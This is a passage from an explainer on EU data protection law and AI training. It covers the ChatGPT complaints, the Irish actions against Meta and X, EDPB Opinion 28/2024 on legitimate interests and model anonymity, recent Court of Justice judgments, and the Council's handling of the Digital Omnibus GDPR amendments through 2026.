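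Olejnik's lawyer, Gawronski, had anticipated the problem in the August 2023 complaint by citing a 2019 French decision against Google. France's authority kept that case because Google's Irish office did not make the decisions about the data. The argument was sound for OpenAI in 2023, when the American company still ran the service for Europeans, but it became harder to make after February 2024.

The Polish authority kept the case anyway. In May 2025 its president expected to issue a decision within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No decision in the Polish or Norwegian case seems to have become public since. If the Polish authority rules against OpenAI, the company will probably cite the Court of Rome's judgment, although that judgment does not bind Polish courts.

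The taskforce eventually moved on to other companies. In 2024 the authorities voted 18 to 12 against extending its work to other generative AI tools, according to Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’*. They changed course in February 2025, when DeepSeek's sudden popularity prompted several of them to act at once. The EDPB widened the taskforce's remit to AI enforcement in general and announced a quick response team for urgent matters, according to The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025). Little about its later work appears to be public. The wider remit makes most sense for companies that, like DeepSeek, have no lead authority.

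## Training models on personal data and the proposal to change the GDPR

Neither Italy's Garante nor the taskforce on ChatGPT settled whether a company may train a model on scraped personal data. In May 2024, the taskforce accepted that legitimate interests might be a legal basis for such training if the company took enough precautions. It suggested that OpenAI set precise criteria for what it collects, exclude sources such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training. OpenAI would have to prove that these measures worked.

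The taskforce was stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to use such data unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but the taskforce warned that publicly accessible data do not automatically qualify. If a newspaper reports that Maria Rossi, the dentist in the earlier example, has had cancer, she has not made that public herself.

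### The Irish cases against Meta and X

Ireland's data protection authority soon had to deal with two companies that already held the data they wanted for training AI. Meta planned to start training its models in late June 2024 on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The authority asked it to wait, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan. X was already training its chatbot, Grok, on its users' public posts. In August the authority took X to Ireland's High Court, and X agreed to stop using posts that it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended on 4 September, when X made that commitment permanent.

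The court therefore never decided whether X had a legal basis. On the same day, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for an opinion, explaining that the national authorities had no common position. On 17 December, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which covers AI models. The opinion sets out how authorities should assess cases but does not decide any specific case.

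Meta resumed in May 2025, after it rewrote its notices and made it easier for people to object. The Irish authority did not stop it, and a court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an injunction. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. The 2024 interventions delayed Meta by about eleven months and barred X from using just under three months of posts, without a ruling on the law in either case.

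### Legitimate interests and public posts

Suppose Rossi has a public profile on a social network, where in 2016 she posted her surgery's opening hours, a complaint about her landlord and a photograph of her young daughter. The network now wants to train a chatbot on all its users' public posts. To rely on legitimate interests, it must pass three tests.

The network must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. This requirement is easy to meet, because the EDPB lists developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of a legitimate interest. A vaguer aim, such as "innovation", would probably fail.

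Training on Rossi's posts must also be necessary, which it would not be if the network could build its chatbot without personal data. The network could also use fewer posts, or replace names and email addresses with invented ones, since a language model rarely needs the real ones.

The EDPB tells authorities to look for less intrusive methods that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". This favours the network, which can always argue that less data makes a worse chatbot. In a footnote, however, the EDPB quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice who thought an alternative need only "perform adequately". The EDPB does not reconcile the two standards, although an authority that applied the adviser's could forbid much more training.

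Finally, the network must weigh its interest against those of the people in the posts. The EDPB lists many factors, including how private the data are, how many people they concern, what harm could follow, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Rossi made her posts public, and because she has an account, the network can tell her about its plans directly. But in 2016 she could hardly have expected a chatbot to learn from her complaint about her landlord, and a line in the privacy policy would not by itself prove otherwise. Her daughter never chose to appear on the network. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify using people's data on such a scale, particularly children's.

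If the balance goes against the network, it can try to change the result by taking extra precautions. Precautions the GDPR already requires do not count. The network could wait between collecting the posts and training on them, so that people have time to act, or it could let anyone opt out without giving a reason. Such an opt-out would give Rossi more than Article 21 does, since that article lets her object only on grounds relating to her own situation and lets the network refuse if it shows compelling reasons.

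An outside developer that scraped the same posts would have a harder case, because it has no relationship with Rossi and she may never learn that it exists. The EDPB suggests that developers who scrape data skip websites on sensitive subjects, respect machine-readable signals that a site doesn't want to be scraped, and keep a list that people can join to opt out before collection begins. None of these measures is compulsory in every case, so two authorities could apply the opinion faithfully and still disagree about the same developer.

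The EDPB left sensitive data out of its analysis, which is a serious gap. It did cite a Court of Justice ruling on data that a company collects in bulk and cannot separate at the time of collection. Under that ruling, if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set. Billions of web pages are certain to include information about somebody's illness or religion, so the ruling, taken literally, would make most large-scale scraping unlawful, even for a developer that passed all three tests.

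### Whether the model itself contains personal data

If a finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. The EDPB refused to accept as a general rule the Hamburg authority's view that language models store no personal data. Information from the training data may remain in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and it may be possible to extract it.

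The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data. One is that someone could extract personal data directly from the model. The other is that a query could return personal data, whether or not the user was looking for them. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain such data.

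A filter that blocks certain answers may not be enough to make a model anonymous, because someone with a copy of the model can bypass it. Developers can point to the sources they excluded, the personal data they removed, or their use of differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model. They can also test the model by attacking it themselves, but resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If a developer claims that a model is anonymous but cannot document it, the authority may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

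A general-purpose chatbot's model seems very unlikely to qualify as anonymous. The EDPB says no model can be anonymous if it is designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may learn to recognise public figures. A fraud-detection model that only a bank's own staff can use has a better chance, because fewer people can attack it.

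The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026* (2026), an essay on the year ahead in data protection, criticizes the opinion more sharply. Its author, who writes in the first person, may well be Zanfir-Fortuna. The author calls the EDPB's answer "convoluted" and objects that the EDPB assessed the model as a whole instead of the pieces of information inside it. This might begin a shift from regulating personal data to regulating "personal" models. The EDPB did not explain what such a model would mean for people's rights. If a model counts as personal data about Rossi and millions of others, it is unclear what the company should send her when she asks for a copy of her data.

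The essay also described the opinion as "ostensibly shelved" during 2025, because it did not seem to appear in any regulatory action. This may understate the opinion's influence, since Meta cited it in support of its approach when announcing in April 2025 that it would resume training.

The author returned to the question because of a copyright case. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a language model was a copy of song lyrics from its training data, because its weights contained them in a form that the model could reproduce. An appeal was pending when the essay appeared. The judgment makes it harder to argue that a model is only statistics and stores nothing. It does not show that a model stores facts about ordinary people, because popular lyrics appear on many web pages, while a fact such as Rossi's quarrel with a patient may appear on only one.

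### Models trained unlawfully

The Irish authority also asked what happens to a model if its developer had no right to use the training data. The EDPB answered with three scenarios.

| Situation | Consequence for later use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and its developer uses it | Authorities decide case by case. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for the later use, the unlawful training counts against it. |
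| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company should have checked how the developer got the data, and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training should not affect it. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that the model processes. |

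An authority can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data or order the developer to erase part of the training set. If erasing only part is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole set or even the model, provided this is proportionate. Such an order would go well beyond the Garante's fine for OpenAI, which did not affect the model. National law can add to these powers. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

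A developer that trained a model unlawfully could therefore be fined but still keep the model if it is anonymous. That may be defensible, because an anonymous model no longer puts anyone's personal data at risk. But it also gives the developer a strong reason to claim anonymity, so much depends on how strictly authorities apply the test for anonymity.

### The SRB and Russmedia judgments

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on when coded data are personal data. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, explains in *When data relate to us* that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU banking agency, had collected comments from the shareholders of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with random codes and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the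 SRB should have told the shareholders. A lower court annulled that decision, but the CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

The Court of Justice held that a person's opinions are inherently information about that person. According to *Rethinking Personal Data*, a guest post by the lawyer Cédric Burton for the Future of Privacy Forum, the court also held that whether coded data are personal depends on the context. The data in the case were personal for the Single Resolution Board, which could match the codes to names, but may not be for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

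The judgment matters most for AI when a developer buys or receives a coded dataset, such as hospital records without names, which might not be personal data for that developer. It helps developers much less with scraped text. The newspaper story names Rossi, so any developer that copies it can identify her.

In December 2025, Zanfir-Fortuna (2025) wrote on Bluesky, where she posts in a personal capacity, that others might use the judgment "to upend the whole data protection system". She therefore thought it imperative to study the Court's findings closely, and published a long commentary on both SRB judgments on her own website. In another post, she compared the case to a "small grenade" that had been in the making since 2018, ready for the first attempt to rewrite the GDPR.

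That month she also shared a video about how investigators had found a Russian spy through her cat, and called it a case study of what means are "reasonably likely" to identify someone. The example suggests that she reads this test broadly, since it shows that seemingly harmless information, such as a pet's microchip number, can lead to the pet's owner.

In its December 2025 Russmedia judgment, the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was a joint controller with a user whose advertisement contained sensitive personal data. Zanfir-Fortuna rejected the complaint that this would force platforms to monitor everything users post, pointing out that the Court had addressed it. She also quoted the Court's statement that companies must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data, adding "CC: AI developers". She said it was the Court's first statement on the point.

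This is the closest she seems to have come to a view on chatbots' false statements about people. She evidently thinks the duty applies to AI developers, but she does not say in the post what they must do to meet it. Russmedia may also make it harder for a chatbot's maker to blame the user whose question prompted an answer, because the marketplace was responsible for an advertisement that a user had written. The comparison is imperfect because the marketplace published the advertisement to the world, while a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person.

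### The Commission's proposal

According to the Future of Privacy Forum essay, two representatives of the European Commission said at a Brussels conference in January 2025 that the Commission did not intend to reopen the GDPR. That November, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws.

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh those interests against those of the people whose data they use, and would have to give those people an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to make it easier to use sensitive data in AI, which would address the problem that the EDPB had left aside. Companies can already rely on legitimate interests if they pass the three tests, so Article 88c would mainly add legal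 certainty, because authorities could hardly keep doubting that this legal basis is available for training.

The change to the definition of personal data would affect far more than AI. Under the earlier reading, as summarised by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), data can be personal if anyone, even a third party, could identify the people concerned by means they are reasonably likely to use. Under the proposal, a company that could not identify the people in its data would not be handling personal data, even if a later recipient could identify them. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission said it was taking account of the SRB judgment.

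One objection in the Future of Privacy Forum essay is that a company could then publish such data, or pass them to someone able to identify the people, without any duty under the GDPR. The new wording would also leave authorities little room to apply the Court's test case by case. Many countries have copied the GDPR's definition, so other legislatures might eventually copy the narrower one too.

This change might also have weakened the EDPB's test for anonymous models, which considers the means of extracting personal data available to anyone, not only to the developer. A developer could have argued that it had no realistic way to extract personal data from its own model, even if a skilled attacker did. That argument would be weak for a chatbot that reveals personal data in response to ordinary questions, since the developer can ask those questions too.

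### Objections and the Council's changes

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded with a joint opinion. It was unfavourable to the new definition, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then rejected the definition in a draft dated 20 February, according to *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026). However, the two authorities supported Article 88c on condition that the legislators added safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. They therefore accepted the principle that noyb opposes.

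EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the Council's deletions, which also included a new definition of scientific research and changes to the rules on automated decisions. The Council then went further than the authorities had asked and rejected Article 88c altogether in its second draft of 15 April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a draft of 21 May still left the article out.

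By the autumn, the change was possible again. Ireland had taken over from Cyprus as chair of the Council's meetings in July. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that by early October the member states looked likely to approve what critics called a blanket permission for AI training. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states agreed their position on 21 October.

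White of the IAPP reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council of the EU kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. An earlier Council working paper proposed setting such standards through an Article 29a, which would move some of the GDPR's explanatory text on identifiability into the binding part and ask the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

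Article 88c returned as Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, it would allow companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen considers this only partly new, because many AI companies already rely on this basis and the article would settle a legal dispute about doing so.

noyb regards it as a radical change. In a press release, noyb's *AI* (2026), it argues that using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, even if the people concerned had never been customers or had typed the data into a chat decades ago. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". noyb also expects the largest American companies to benefit most, since few European ones have comparable data or capital.

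The disagreement is about how to read the reference in Article 88bis to Article 6(1)(f), the existing rule on legitimate interests. If the reference brings in the whole rule, a company would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's interests do not outweigh its own, so noyb's "automatically" would be too strong. If courts instead took Article 88bis to mean that the legislature had already weighed these interests, noyb would be largely right. It would be safer to specify in the text which reading applies.

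noyb's criticism of the safeguards is more convincing. The Council added references to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on companies' general duty to comply, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. If that is all the article contains, Rossi would lose the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed, and would again need reasons relating to her own situation. The Council would also have ignored the condition on which the EDPB and the Supervisor had supported the idea.

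The Future of Privacy Forum essay identified two major shifts in the Commission's proposal: the narrower definition and the end of a data protection law that treats all technologies alike. The Council has rejected the narrower definition but accepted special rules for AI. Zanfir-Fortuna does not appear to have commented publicly on the Council's October text.

As of December 2026, none of this is law. The separate omnibus on the AI Act has been in force since July, but the European Parliament had no position on the GDPR amendments when the Council agreed its own text (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Cornelißen expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. Parliament must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and any part of the text could still change.
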